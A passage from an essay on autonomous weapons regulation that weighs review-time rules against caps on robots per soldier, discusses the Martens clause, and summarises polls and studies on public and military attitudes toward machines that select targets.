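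All five texts deal with the quality of the human decision and leave the number of robots to the army. A specific enough rule about quality could still limit that number. Suppose the Geneva instrument required that a person have time to examine each target before approving it. With the earlier invented figures, in which each robot nominates a target every ten minutes and a careful review takes 90 seconds, twelve robots would require 18 minutes of review every ten minutes. The commander could comply only by giving up at least half of his robots, making them wait, or getting help.

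The American objection to one standard for every weapon is stronger against a fixed cap on robots per person. A limit of five would forbid a planner from sending twenty drones against a fuel depot he had studied all morning, but it would allow a tired soldier to take five robots into a crowded market. A cap is easier to write than a rule about time but no easier for outsiders to verify, because a photograph of twelve robots does not show how many people command them.

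### Public conscience and the polls

Campaigners also appeal to the Martens clause, named after a Russian diplomat at the 1899 Hague peace conference. The clause protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" when no treaty covers a case. The 1977 Protocol repeats it. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon illegal by itself or only helps them interpret other rules. In 1996 the International Court of Justice praised the clause as a way of dealing with new military technology, but did not find nuclear weapons illegal in all circumstances.

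Campaigners cite opinion polls as evidence of public conscience. In 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 26 countries about weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, and 61 per cent opposed their use in war. An earlier Ipsos poll in 23 countries found 56 per cent opposed, and a later one in 28 countries, published in 2021, found 62 per cent opposed. Opposition was fairly steady across the three polls.

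Two thirds of the opponents in 2018 objected on moral grounds that armies should never let a machine kill. More than half objected that nobody would be held responsible for what the weapons did. Better software would give people with the moral objection no reason to change their minds.

Others do change their minds when the question changes. Horowitz, who later defended the Pentagon's directive to reporters, tested this in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Americans were much more willing to use autonomous weapons if the weapons would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues found that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they believed the weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. General polls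 don't specify these conditions, so respondents have to make their own assumptions.

The evidence on what military personnel think of autonomous weapons is mixed. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that 55 per cent of about 1,000 Americans opposed them and that serving troops were the most opposed, but a sample of that size contains few serving troops. Neither the West Point cadets' enthusiasm for AI nor Lushenko's survey of officers' trust in it settles the question, because an officer who trusts AI to sort photographs could still oppose weapons that choose their own targets.

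These polls are decent evidence that most people dislike the idea of a machine that chooses whom to kill, but poor evidence about robot teams, because pollsters did not ask how many robots one soldier should command if he approves every shot. Answers to that question would again depend on the wording. A campaigner might ask whether one soldier should be allowed to decide on killings by thirty robots at once. An army might ask whether it should send thirty robots into a town instead of thirty soldiers, with an officer approving every shot. Many people would probably say no to the first and yes to the second, although both describe the same platoon.
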